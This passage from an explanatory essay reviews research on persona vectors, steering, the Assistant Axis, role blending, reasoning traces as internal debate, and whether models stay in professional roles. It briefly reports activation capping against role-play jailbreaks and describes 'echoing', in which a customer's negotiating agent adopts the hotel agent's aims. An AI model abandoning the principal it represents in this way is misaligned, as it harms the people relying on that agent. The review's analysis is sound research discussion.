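*Steering* adds a multiple of the vector v as the model writes: new activation = old activation + αv. With α = 0.5, an activation of (4, 4) becomes (5, 3.5). A negative α pushes the model away from the persona, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a way to suppress traits that later training has introduced by accident. Researchers can also monitor the persona without steering, by measuring how far the model's activations lie along v.

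It was not obvious that a profession would have its own direction in a model's activations, distinct from that of its subject. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested six occupations on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The occupations included a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who know many of the same things but have different jobs. Every role answered the same 90 questions, only 15 of them from its own field. For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's activations under its default prompt from its activations in the role.

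The lawyer's and the professor's vectors were 49 to 53 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama, where 0 degrees means the same direction and 90 means unrelated directions. Each of 30 repeated extractions was closest to its own role. A role's vector was also similar whether it came from questions inside or outside the role's field. In Qwen, these two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.37 for different roles. This is fairly good evidence that the model represents something about a professional role beyond its subject.

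Steering with the vectors worked less well. When Qwen was given no role, a judge model rated 9.3 percent of its answers both coherent and fully in role. Adding the role's vector raised this to 32 percent, about the same as an ordinary role prompt. But on questions from the role's own field, the prompt succeeded 80 percent of the time and the vector only 55.6 percent. Llama's vectors were also stable and distinct, but they raised success by at most 7 percentage points, and the prompt stayed about 20 points ahead. So a vector can identify a role reliably without giving much control over it. Larger models may behave differently.

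### Where professional roles lie

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped a much wider range of characters in three larger open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from engineer to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's vector.

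Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions in which the role vectors differed most. The main one was very similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end, and roles such as the reviewer, the consultant and, in Gemma, the engineer and the analyst were at the other. The default assistant, the character that answers when no other is requested, was almost at the professional end. Based on this, they defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

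Gemma showed nearly the same pattern before it was trained as an assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma and Llama without assistant training towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. The assistant therefore seems to come partly from professionals in the original training text. This fits the persona selection model, the view that training picks out one of the many characters a model can portray.

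By default, then, an engineer's role prompt may produce something closer to an assistant doing engineering than to an engineer. Lu and colleagues took 50 roles near the assistant end, prompted models to play them, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Playing a debugger, Qwen still answered with its own name and developer. After they steered it away from the assistant end, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Two professional roles can still differ in other directions, since it took between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70 percent of the variation among role vectors.

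The default persona also shifts during conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Help with coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious moved them well away from it. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next answer's position, but it predicted the change from the previous answer poorly. This suggests that a persona is more like a response to the current text than a lasting setting, though the latest message itself depends on the conversation before it. An argument about load tests should cause fairly little drift, since it resembles the coding conversations.

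To stop harmful drift, Lu and colleagues tried *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis. With a minimum of 5, the method raises an activation at 3 by 2 along the axis and leaves anything above 5 unchanged. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that try to break a model's rules through role-play, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The tests did not measure how well a capped model keeps to a professional role. All three models also lacked a mixture of experts and ran without extended reasoning.

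### Several roles in one vector

If roles are directions, one model could perhaps combine them without any conversation. *One Model, Many Minds* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Mixture of Roles that is built to do this. Like a mixture of experts, it has a router, but this router chooses among vectors that represent roles.

The vectors form a *codebook*. Zeng and colleagues started it with persona vectors for seven roles, including a software engineer, a skeptic and a doctor, and filled the remaining entries with blends of these. For each question, the router scores every entry, keeps the few with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights w_n that add up to 1. The blended vector is v = Σ w_n e_n, where e_n is the nth entry. The system rescales v and adds it once, at the middle layer, to the activation of the question's last token. The resulting change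 in the activation's direction grew through the later layers, from an average of about 12 degrees at the middle layer to more than 40 degrees at the last.

Training adjusted the codebook first, then the router, then both, and finally the router again, this time by rewarding good answers. The language model's weights never changed. The table gives average accuracy (%) over five sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and medicine.

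| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 65.92 | 69.72 |
| One role prompt (average of seven roles) | 66.61 | 69.79 |
| Equal blend of fixed vectors (BILLY) | 66.64 | 69.96 |
| Best method with one fixed vector (average of seven roles) | 68.36 | 70.51 |
| Debate among several instances | 68.64 | 71.60 |
| Best team (AgentVerse) | 69.28 | 72.40 |
| Mixture of Roles | 69.32 | 71.48 |

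Mixture of Roles matched the best team on Llama and came within a point of it on Qwen, using about a twentieth of the teams' tokens. A firm with many routine questions might reasonably choose it for that reason. Blending improves accuracy less than the comparison with no role suggests, because one fixed vector came within a point of Mixture of Roles on both models. Zeng and colleagues also trained their system with rewards designed for these benchmarks, while the teams relied on prompts.

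The router's choices look sensible. For mathematics it relied heavily on the entry that began as a mathematician, and for medical questions it combined those that began as a teacher, a skeptic and a doctor. But training changed the entries, so their original names may no longer describe them well.

### Does a blend keep the conflict?

Mixture of Roles prompts its software engineer for a procedure and a test of the answer. The skeptic's prompt begins, "Distrust the first answer that comes to mind." Both prompts encourage careful checking, but the two roles may differ on when to stop. Suppose we represent each role with two numbers, the first for willingness to accept an answer that has passed its tests and the second for attention to unusual cases. If the engineer is (2, 2) and the skeptic is (−2, 2), an equal blend is (0, 2), which fully preserves their shared attention to unusual cases but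 cancels their disagreement about accepting answers.

Unequal weights would not restore the disagreement. With 0.7 for the engineer and 0.3 for the skeptic, the blend is (0.8, 2), a mild version of the engineer's position. The router has in effect chosen between the positions before the model has developed the case for either. Later layers cannot recover the two positions either. Two roles that agreed completely at (0, 2) would produce the same blend as the engineer and the skeptic with equal weights, and the model would do the same computation from that layer on.

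Real activations have thousands of numbers, so two role vectors need not oppose each other so directly, and parts of both can survive. In BILLY, Pai and colleagues averaged the vectors of an environmentalist and a creative professional and asked the model for a new kind of hospital. With the environmentalist vector alone, the model had suggested community gardens. With the averaged vector, it suggested "Fractal Forests" of gardens under glass domes. Measurements inside the model showed that the averaged vector shifted it towards both personas, while a prompt asking for both roles shifted it only towards the creative one.

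These personas fit together easily, since one supplied much of the substance and the other the style. An engineer and a manager who want opposite things on Friday are a harder case, and neither BILLY's hospital example nor the benchmark questions in *One Model, Many Minds* test it. A better test would blend those two, vary the number of lost bookings, and see whether the recommendation changes and whether the model can still state the engineer's objection. The blended model might pass, since any model can write arguments for both sides, but it would write them from one combined position. Blending integrates the two perspectives with very little computation, but it doesn't keep them separate, so there are no independent judgments from Wednesday against which to check the final plan.

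### Keeping track of who believes what

A persona vector may carry some of a role's aims and its standard of proof, but not the test logs. To play the whole team in one context, a model also has to track which character knows which facts. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models do this in simple stories where two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. It intervenes on the model's internal activations to find which ones the answers depend on.

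Suppose the engineer fills a bottle with tea and the manager fills a cup with coffee. As the model processes the story, it marks the characters, objects and contents by their order: first or second character, first or second object, first or second content. Alongside "coffee", it stores the markers for the second character and the second object. If someone then asks what the manager believes is in the cup, the model answers in two steps:

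- The *binding lookback* uses the markers for "manager" and "cup" to find the matching record, and retrieves the marker for the second content.
- The *answer lookback* uses that marker to find the word itself, "coffee".

Both steps use attention, the part of a model that lets one token use information stored at earlier tokens. If the story also says that the manager watched the engineer, the model creates another marker for who can see whom. A *visibility lookback* uses this marker to retrieve what the engineer did and add it to the manager's beliefs. The model can then answer that the manager believes there is tea in the bottle.

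So a model can keep separate records for several characters without needing a separate instance for each. This is one way to hold several perspectives, though the stories are much simpler than an office. Knowing a fact, such as what is in a cup, is also different from caring about an outcome, such as whether a customer loses a booking.

However, the records share one context, and the lookback mechanism doesn't stop the model from using the manager's information when it writes the engineer's part. GPT-4o similarly leaked secrets between the characters it scripted. A model could correctly answer that the engineer hasn't read the contract and still skew the engineer's risk estimate towards Friday.

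## Is a model's reasoning an internal debate?

The roles described so far came from a prompt or from a vector that researchers added. Many current models are *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought, or *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of text that led to a reward become more likely. Even when nobody has assigned any roles, the traces read something like an argument, with many remarks such as "wait" and "no, actually". If such remarks come from distinct viewpoints inside the model, a single instance may already hold several perspectives, and a developer would have less need to build a team out of prompts.

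Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that a model's reasoning is an internal debate in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They propose that reasoning models reach better answers by simulating an exchange among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They call this a "society of thought", a phrase that recalls Marvin Minsky's "society of mind".

### Counting questions and objections

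Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. The most useful comparisons are between closely related models. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same base model, but DeepSeek trained only R1 to reason at length. QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct are a similar pair. Kim and colleagues instructed the models without this training to reason before answering, so those models produced reasoning traces too.

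A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four behaviors in each trace:

- *Question and answer*: the trace poses a question and then answers it.
- *Perspective shift*: it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- *Conflict of perspectives*: it disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- *Reconciliation*: it combines conflicting views into one.

Reasoning models write longer traces, which have more room for all four. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation for each behavior, which in simplified form is

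Y = β · R + γ · log(length) + μ + error.

Y is 1 if the trace shows the behavior more than once and 0 otherwise. R is 1 for the reasoning model and 0 for its relative, and μ is a separate constant for each problem. β is the difference between the two models on the same problems, after adjusting for length. The table gives β in percentage points.

| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen-2.5 |
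|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | not given | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The differences are large, and the judge's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. The missing figure for conflict is a weakness, because conflict is the behavior closest to debate. The results also come from only two families of models. Jack Clark wondered in the newsletter Import AI (2026) why researchers from Google had not tested a Google model.

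DeepSeek-R1 showed more of these behaviors on harder problems, as one would expect if they were useful. But they seem to explain only part of its accuracy advantage. In a statistical model of the paths from reasoning training to accuracy, Kim and colleagues attributed a little over 20 percent of the effect to conversational behaviors and to social roles such as agreeing and asking for suggestions. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, states that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage. The earlier estimate doesn't support that claim, because it is based on correlations and covers only about a fifth of the effect.

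### Amplifying an "Oh!"

The steering experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. Kim and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. This tool breaks the model's activations down into 32,768 *features*, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They chose a feature that responds to words like "Oh!" when a speaker expresses surprise or realization.

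The model played 1,024 rounds of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Its accuracy was 27.1 percent without steering. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Amplifying it also increased all four conversational behaviors.

In one round, the model had to make 75 from the numbers 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it gave a short, wrong answer that used numbers it hadn't been given, including 2.5 and 1.5. With the feature amplified, it tried and abandoned one combination after another until it found that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 100 − 25 = 75.

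The second trace is also much longer than the first. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviors, but they did not adjust the accuracy figures. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from making more attempts, whether or not the attempts resemble a conversation.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond the "Oh!" feature. When Kim and colleagues amplified randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy was only about 4 percentage points higher than with random non-conversational ones. Most of the 28-point gain must therefore come from something more specific than conversational style. Noticing a mistake is a plausible candidate, and one person can do that alone. About a third of the sampled uses of the "Oh!" feature were not in conversations.

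*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed and mostly admiring forum essay, raises the possibility that the feature triggers some unknown internal process that produces both the better reasoning and the conversational text. The dialogue would then accompany the improvement without causing it.

Other evidence suggests that changing direction often doesn't help. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined shifts such as "Wait... let's reevaluate" in Qwen2.5 and Llama models during reinforcement learning. The shifts occurred in about 6 percent of traces and generally did not improve accuracy. Traces with shifts were typically less accurate. This doesn't directly contradict the steering result, because a model probably reconsiders more often when it is already having difficulty, so reconsidering could help and still be more common in wrong answers. But we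 can't assume that every "wait" in a trace is a sign of a useful second opinion.

### What a reward for correct answers produces

Kim and colleagues also asked whether conversational behavior would develop if nobody rewarded it. They started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model without instruction training, and had it play Countdown. The reward was

0.9 × (correct answer) + 0.1 × (correct format),

with each term either 0 or 1. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent. Questions and conflicts became more frequent throughout. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, as the model began to find answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation barely increased.

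By step 120 the traces included remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". The judge found two personas in them, and Kim and colleagues interpret "we" as the personas recognizing that they are a group. That interpretation seems doubtful, since mathematicians write "we" in proofs they wrote alone. It is more impressive that conversational behavior appeared without a direct reward. This suggests that asking questions and rejecting bad attempts help with Countdown, although the model may have learned the conversational form from the human dialogue in its original training text.

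In a further experiment, two copies of the model first trained on worked solutions to 500 Countdown problems, then went through the same reinforcement learning. One copy learned from dialogues between two to four characters, and the other from monologues that solved the same problems. At step 40, the dialogue copy solved about 38 percent of test problems and the monologue copy about 28 percent, but they eventually reached similar accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, the gap was larger and lasted longer. At step 150, the dialogue copy solved 40 percent and the monologue copy 18 percent.

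*A closer look* treats this as perhaps the strongest evidence in the study, because the problems and answers were the same and only the format differed. But the published examples suggest something else differed too. In the sample dialogue, one character notices that 5 × 4 gives 20 when the target is 32, and another starts to recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution. If these samples are typical, the dialogue copy learned from examples of making and correcting mistakes that the monologue copy did not get. A fairer comparison would use monologues with the same false starts.

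Training on Countdown dialogues also helped a model learn a very different task, detecting false political headlines. But that model was compared with one that had no worked examples, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from dialogue and how much from having examples at all.

### Seven voices for one sentence

Kim and colleagues asked the judge to count behaviors, decide how many perspectives each trace contained, describe each perspective's personality and expertise, and assign every part of the text to one of them.

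The task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge divided DeepSeek-R1's trace among seven voices. Voice 1 explains the verb and lists synonyms, and voice 2 keeps returning to the instruction. Voice 3 proposes new versions, and voice 4 comments on their style, noting, for example, that "burning fire" is redundant.

Later, voice 3 suggests "I cast my deep-seated hatred into the roaring flames." Voice 6 objects that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original and that the rewrite shouldn't add ideas, which the judge marks as disagreement. Voice 7 then resolves this by saying "let's stick to the original meaning without adding extra adjectives", which the judge marks as reconciliation. The final answer is "I hurled my hatred into the flames."

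After the objection, "deep-seated" never returns, and the final version has no extra adjective. In the terms used earlier for holding a perspective, the concern for accuracy changed the decision, though only about one word. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on the same task contained no disagreement, and the judge found only one voice in it.

Seven participants are harder to see in the rest of the annotation. Voice 7 rules out extra adjectives, but soon afterwards announces a "final choice" that ends in "the blazing inferno". Voice 6 objects again, this time that an inferno may be too strong. If voice 7 were a colleague, we would say it had forgotten its own decision.

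One long passage, containing the "blazing inferno" proposal, the objection to it and several alternatives, also appears twice in the annotation. The judge first divides the passage among five voices, then assigns all of it to voice 3 but still counts five conflicts of perspective in it. So under the judge's own labels, the same words can be read as an argument among five participants or as one participant thinking aloud.

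The judge also made smaller errors. It marked several candidate sentences, such as "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze", as showing antagonism, apparently because it misclassified the hatred in the sentence as hostility between the voices. This is one trace out of thousands, and its subject is unusual, so the errors don't undermine the overall counts. They are a reason for care with claims about who is speaking.

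### Can the judge recognize a single speaker?

Kim and colleagues tested the judge on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76 percent with three and 69 percent with four. Its accuracy was 73 percent when weighted to match the number of voices it found in the models' traces. These scores are well above chance, although the researchers matched the judge's labels to the speakers in the way that gave the highest accuracy.

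But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test measures how well the judge separates real speakers, not how often it finds several people in a text by one author, which is the error that matters most here. Suppose the engineer investigating the lost bookings writes in a notebook: "Perhaps the database timed out. No, the log shows that it answered. So what about the payment service?" This note contains a question, a change of approach and a conflict by the study's definitions, even though one person wrote it. Diaries, notebooks and single-author proofs would have made a useful second test.

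*A closer look* estimates from one of the study's charts that the judge found an average of 2.9 perspectives in the reasoning models' traces and 1.4 in the others. So the two kinds of text do differ, but the difference could be in how often the writer reconsiders rather than in the number of writers.

The personality results have a similar weakness. For each voice, the judge filled in a ten-item questionnaire with statements such as "tends to find fault with others". Voices in reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in agreeableness and neuroticism than voices in other models' traces did. But if the judge puts most of the objections under one voice, that voice will seem disagreeable. In a chemistry problem, the judge gave a "Critical Verifier" the lowest possible score for agreeableness. Some of the diversity in personality may therefore come from the judge sorting sentences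 by function.

Kim and colleagues also looked for evidence inside the models. DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise than other models' traces did. This check has the advantage of not requiring the text to be divided into voices. However, another model classified the features, and it labeled 15,436 of the 32,768 as related to expertise. Because that category includes almost half of all features, activating more of them may mostly reflect more varied text.

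Kim and colleagues say they do not aim "to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. *A closer look* lists three explanations that fit the results equally well. The model may have learned that certain ways of talking help it reason. It may have internal representations of several reasoners that really exchange ideas. Or it may combine various hypotheses and strategies into text that happens to resemble a conversation. Deciding among these requires evidence from the model's activations that doesn't start from how the text reads.

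### Tracking eight personas through a trace

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for such evidence. They made persona vectors for eight reasoning personas: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. As a model generated each token, they measured how far its activation lay along each vector:

s = (v · a) / |v|,

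where v is the persona vector, a is the activation and |v| is the vector's length. If v is (3, 4) and a is (2, 1), the score is (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. The eight scores over the whole trace form what Herrmann and colleagues call a *polylogue*.

On average, the interpreter's score was highest at the start and the arbiter's at the end, with the explorer and the solver active in between, which is a sensible order for solving a problem. It is less clear that the scores tracked eight different things. Herrmann and colleagues measured how distinct the vectors were with the *effective rank*, 1 / Σp², where each p is the share of the vectors' total variation along one independent direction. Two equal shares give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. Eight fully distinct and equally strong personas would have an effective rank of 8. The four models had effective ranks between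 1.85 and 3.74.

The solver's and verifier's vectors were especially close, which weakens the case that the model contains an independent critic. But some of the overlap may come from the method, because Herrmann and colleagues used the same prompt template for every persona.

The researchers also compared the activations with the text. A separate model labeled each paragraph with the persona it expressed, and the researchers checked how highly the activations ranked that persona. The agreement score is 1 if the activations always rank it first and about 0.34 if the ranking is random. The "frequency" column shows the score from always ranking the personas by how common they are, without using the activations.

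| Model | Effective rank | Agreement, activations | Agreement, frequency | Accuracy before steering (%) | Accuracy after steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 3.74 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4 | 48.8 |

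The activations did better than the frequencies for only two of the four models, and only slightly. A paragraph can explore, calculate and check at once, so giving it a single label may understate the agreement. Even so, a voice that seems distinct in the text may not have a distinct counterpart in the activations.

Herrmann and colleagues then used the scores to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. This worked to some extent, but scores along eight random directions worked about as well, so the predictive value can't come from what the personas mean. In the DeepSeek model, the strongest sign of a wrong answer was a high monitor score at the very end. This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* that reconsidering tends to accompany errors.

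The last two columns show the results when Herrmann and colleagues used those predictions to strengthen or weaken particular personas in particular paragraphs. Three models improved, but each was tested on only 504 questions, so Qwen's gain amounts to about four more correct answers. Phi-4-reasoning lost 14.5 points, or about 73 answers. The researchers had chosen the strength and location of the steering using a different set of personas, which may have contributed to the failure.

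They state that the polylogue "does not imply that the model instantiates discrete agents or voices". Their results don't refute Kim and colleagues either. The eight personas are based on the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's account of the stages one person goes through in solving a problem, so an interpreter who reads the question and an arbiter who gives the answer have nothing to disagree about. A direct test would be to extract vectors for opposing positions and check whether the model's activations alternate between them when the text does.

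### Passing viewpoints and lasting roles

Together, these studies are good evidence that reasoning models can produce objections to their own proposals without a role prompt, and that this sometimes improves the answer. This is useful for a team like the one with the Friday deadline, because a reasoning model drafting a release plan might well raise the two lost bookings even if nobody has told it to act as an engineer.

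To hold the engineer's role, a model has to keep applying the engineer's standard of proof after the conversation moves on to the contract, so raising the engineer's objection once is not enough. In the rewriting example, the model stopped following the rule against extra adjectives within a few paragraphs and resumed only after another objection. Neither study tested whether a voice keeps the same position through a trace or from one conversation to the next. Researchers could test consistency within a trace by labeling the voices in the first half and checking whether their positions predict what they say in the second half.

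The voices also lack aims of their own. In the Countdown training, one reward covered the whole trace, and every remark served the goal of reaching the target number. When two attempts conflict in that game, the model can check the arithmetic and drop the one that fails, which may be why reconciliation barely increased. The engineer and the manager can't settle their disagreement with a calculation, because both have a legitimate concern.

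The voices are also not separate in the sense defined earlier, because they share one context. Even a sharp objection in a trace is therefore not an independent judgment.

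## How well does a model stay in a professional role?

The voices in a reasoning trace can come and go within a few paragraphs, but a developer who writes a role prompt wants the role to last. The engineer in the Friday release should weigh the two lost bookings as a real engineer would, not just sound like one, and should keep doing so after the manager has argued for Friday several times. A model can judge like an engineer without staying in the role, and vice versa.

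### What an expert prompt adds

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question with no role, with a general instruction such as "You are an expert economist", and with a detailed prompt for one of 38 expert roles, which a program chose. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers on a five-point scale without being told which prompt had produced them.

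| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The expert prompts made the answers sound more expert and harder to follow, while accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. Answers written with detailed roles were longer and often had more caveats and specialist terms. Compared with answers written with no role, they scored very slightly higher when the user wanted advice (4.40 vs. 4.38) and lower when the user wanted an explanation (4.32 vs. 4.44).

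The accuracy scores here are one model's judgments of open-ended answers, all written by another, small model. But Zeng and colleagues also found that role prompts changed benchmark accuracy by less than a percentage point on average. Calling a model an expert doesn't seem to give it much knowledge that it wasn't already using. A role could still change how the model weighs what it knows, but an accuracy test wouldn't measure that.

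### A judge by the book

Researchers can test whether a role changes a model's judgment by comparing a simulated professional's decisions with those of real professionals. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) did this by repeating with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Each participant decided one of four versions of the same appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and an earlier ruling (the precedent) supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. A judge in such a case may properly consider precedent but not sympathy for the defendant. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge, gave it the case materials with the longest documents summarized, and ran each version 25 times.

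GPT-4o tended to follow precedent and ignore sympathy, as the students did. Sympathy influenced the real judges, and precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the defendant was sympathetic and precedent favored conviction. It upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91 percent of the time for the students and about 40 percent for the judges. In the other three versions, its rate was within 16 percentage points of the judges' rate. These comparisons are rough because only a handful of judges decided each version.

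Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation in its opinions, but dismissed it as irrelevant. They also gave it a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges with different legal philosophies disagree about a case. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold the war crimes conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When it applied legal realism, which lets judges consider moral and practical consequences, it wrote about the need to hold those who enable war crimes accountable.

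GPT-4o could describe the realist's perspective and use its vocabulary, but doing so did not change its decision. When its role was changed to a legal scholar reviewing the trial court's work, it did respond to how sympathetic the defendant was, agreeing more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran count this as a step closer to the judges, though the effect they describe runs in the opposite direction from the judges' own.

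Posner and Saran explain the main result by suggesting that GPT-4o learned the official account of judging, in which judges simply apply rules, because most texts describe judging that way. The real judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy either. If they are right, a model given a professional role will tend to act the way members of that profession describe their work in writing. A model prompted to be an engineer would presumably follow the textbooks and never release software with an unexplained fault, whereas experienced engineers make exceptions that they don't write down. People can disagree about whether that would make the model a worse engineer. Posner and Saran lean towards thinking GPT-4o was a worse judge than the real ones because it decided like a student, but many of their readers thought it was better.

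Newer models were not generally closer to the judges. In 12 of 14 further runs with various models and settings, the decisions were closer to the students'. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, differed from the judges by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges. These results come from a single legal case, and another case might give a different ranking.

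Simulated professionals may also be too similar to one another. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared language models with physicians and psychologists who assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The models scored higher on a measure of intellectual humility and varied less, averaging 41.4 (SD 2.0) compared with 29.0 (SD 8.1) for the human experts. Neither models nor people with higher scores made decisions that better fit their own assessments, so the models' humility may have been mostly a matter of style. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) cites a related finding called "diversity collapse", in which agents with different persona descriptions converge on similar outputs. Three agents that run on the same model under different job titles may therefore provide fewer than three distinct judgments.

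### Measuring whether a role lasts

A model can play a role convincingly in each answer and still go wrong over a whole conversation. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) found that, over a long exchange, simulated legal testimony was smoother and more compressed than real testimony.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of consistency. In each, a judge model compares two pieces of text and returns J = 1 if they are consistent and J = 0 if they are not.

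- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of an agent's messages that fit its role description.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of its messages, from the second onwards, that contradict none of its earlier ones.
- *Q&A consistency* uses a fixed set of questions about the role. After each message, a model answers them from the dialogue so far, and the score is the share of answers that match the role description.

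For a role description P and messages r₁ to r_T, the first two are

prompt-to-line = (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with the minimum taken over all earlier messages r_i.

Because of the minimum, a single contradiction fails a message. Suppose the engineer sends four messages. In the first three, the engineer insists on finding the cause of the lost bookings, but in the fourth, the engineer accepts the release because failures are rare. Prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75, and line-to-line consistency is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the engineer had used the manager's standard of proof in all four messages, line-to-line consistency would be 1 and prompt-to-line consistency would be 0.

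When the small model Gemma 2 2B played a student with a preferred way of learning, it scored 0.93 for agreement with its own earlier messages but only 0.51 for agreement with its role. A developer who checks only for contradictions between the model's messages would therefore miss much of its failure to stay in role.

The measures also can't distinguish drift from persuasion, because an engineer who accepts the release for a good reason will contradict earlier messages too.

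### Fading toward the default

Most tests of personas use short exchanges. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) used dialogues of more than 100 rounds to test seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model played eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a plan for a trip to Lyon or a recipe for shortbread.

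To measure change without generating thousands of long conversations, the researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added the same test questions after each cut. They also scored the characters' knowledge, style and avoidance of remarks such as "as a language model". All three scores fell over the course of the dialogues, and fell further when the user wanted practical help. The characters' answers to personality questions became less like the character's and more like those the same model gives with no persona. The role description was still in the model's context throughout, because none of the dialogues came close to filling it.

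At first, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than models without one, but in the interviews they improved as the persona faded. A manager who checks only whether the work gets done could therefore mistake the loss of a role for progress.

Professional roles may fade differently from fictional characters. Most professional roles already lie near the default end of the Assistant Axis, so an engineer is closer to the model's default than HAL 9000 is. This could make the role more stable, but it could also make fading harder to notice, because a critic who has become helpful and agreeable still sounds professional, unlike a vampire who starts to talk like an assistant. The Friday release is also practical work, and fading was worse in that setting.

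### Echoing

When two agents talk to each other, one can also abandon its own role and take on its partner's language or aims. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) call this "echoing" in their paper *Echoing*. In one of their hotel bookings, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel's agent and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

In more than 2,500 conversations, agents bought cars, booked rooms, ordered supplies or consulted a doctor. Each agent had private instructions, tools and aims. GPT-4o then checked whether either agent had sent messages that belonged to the other's role, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers 91 percent of the time.

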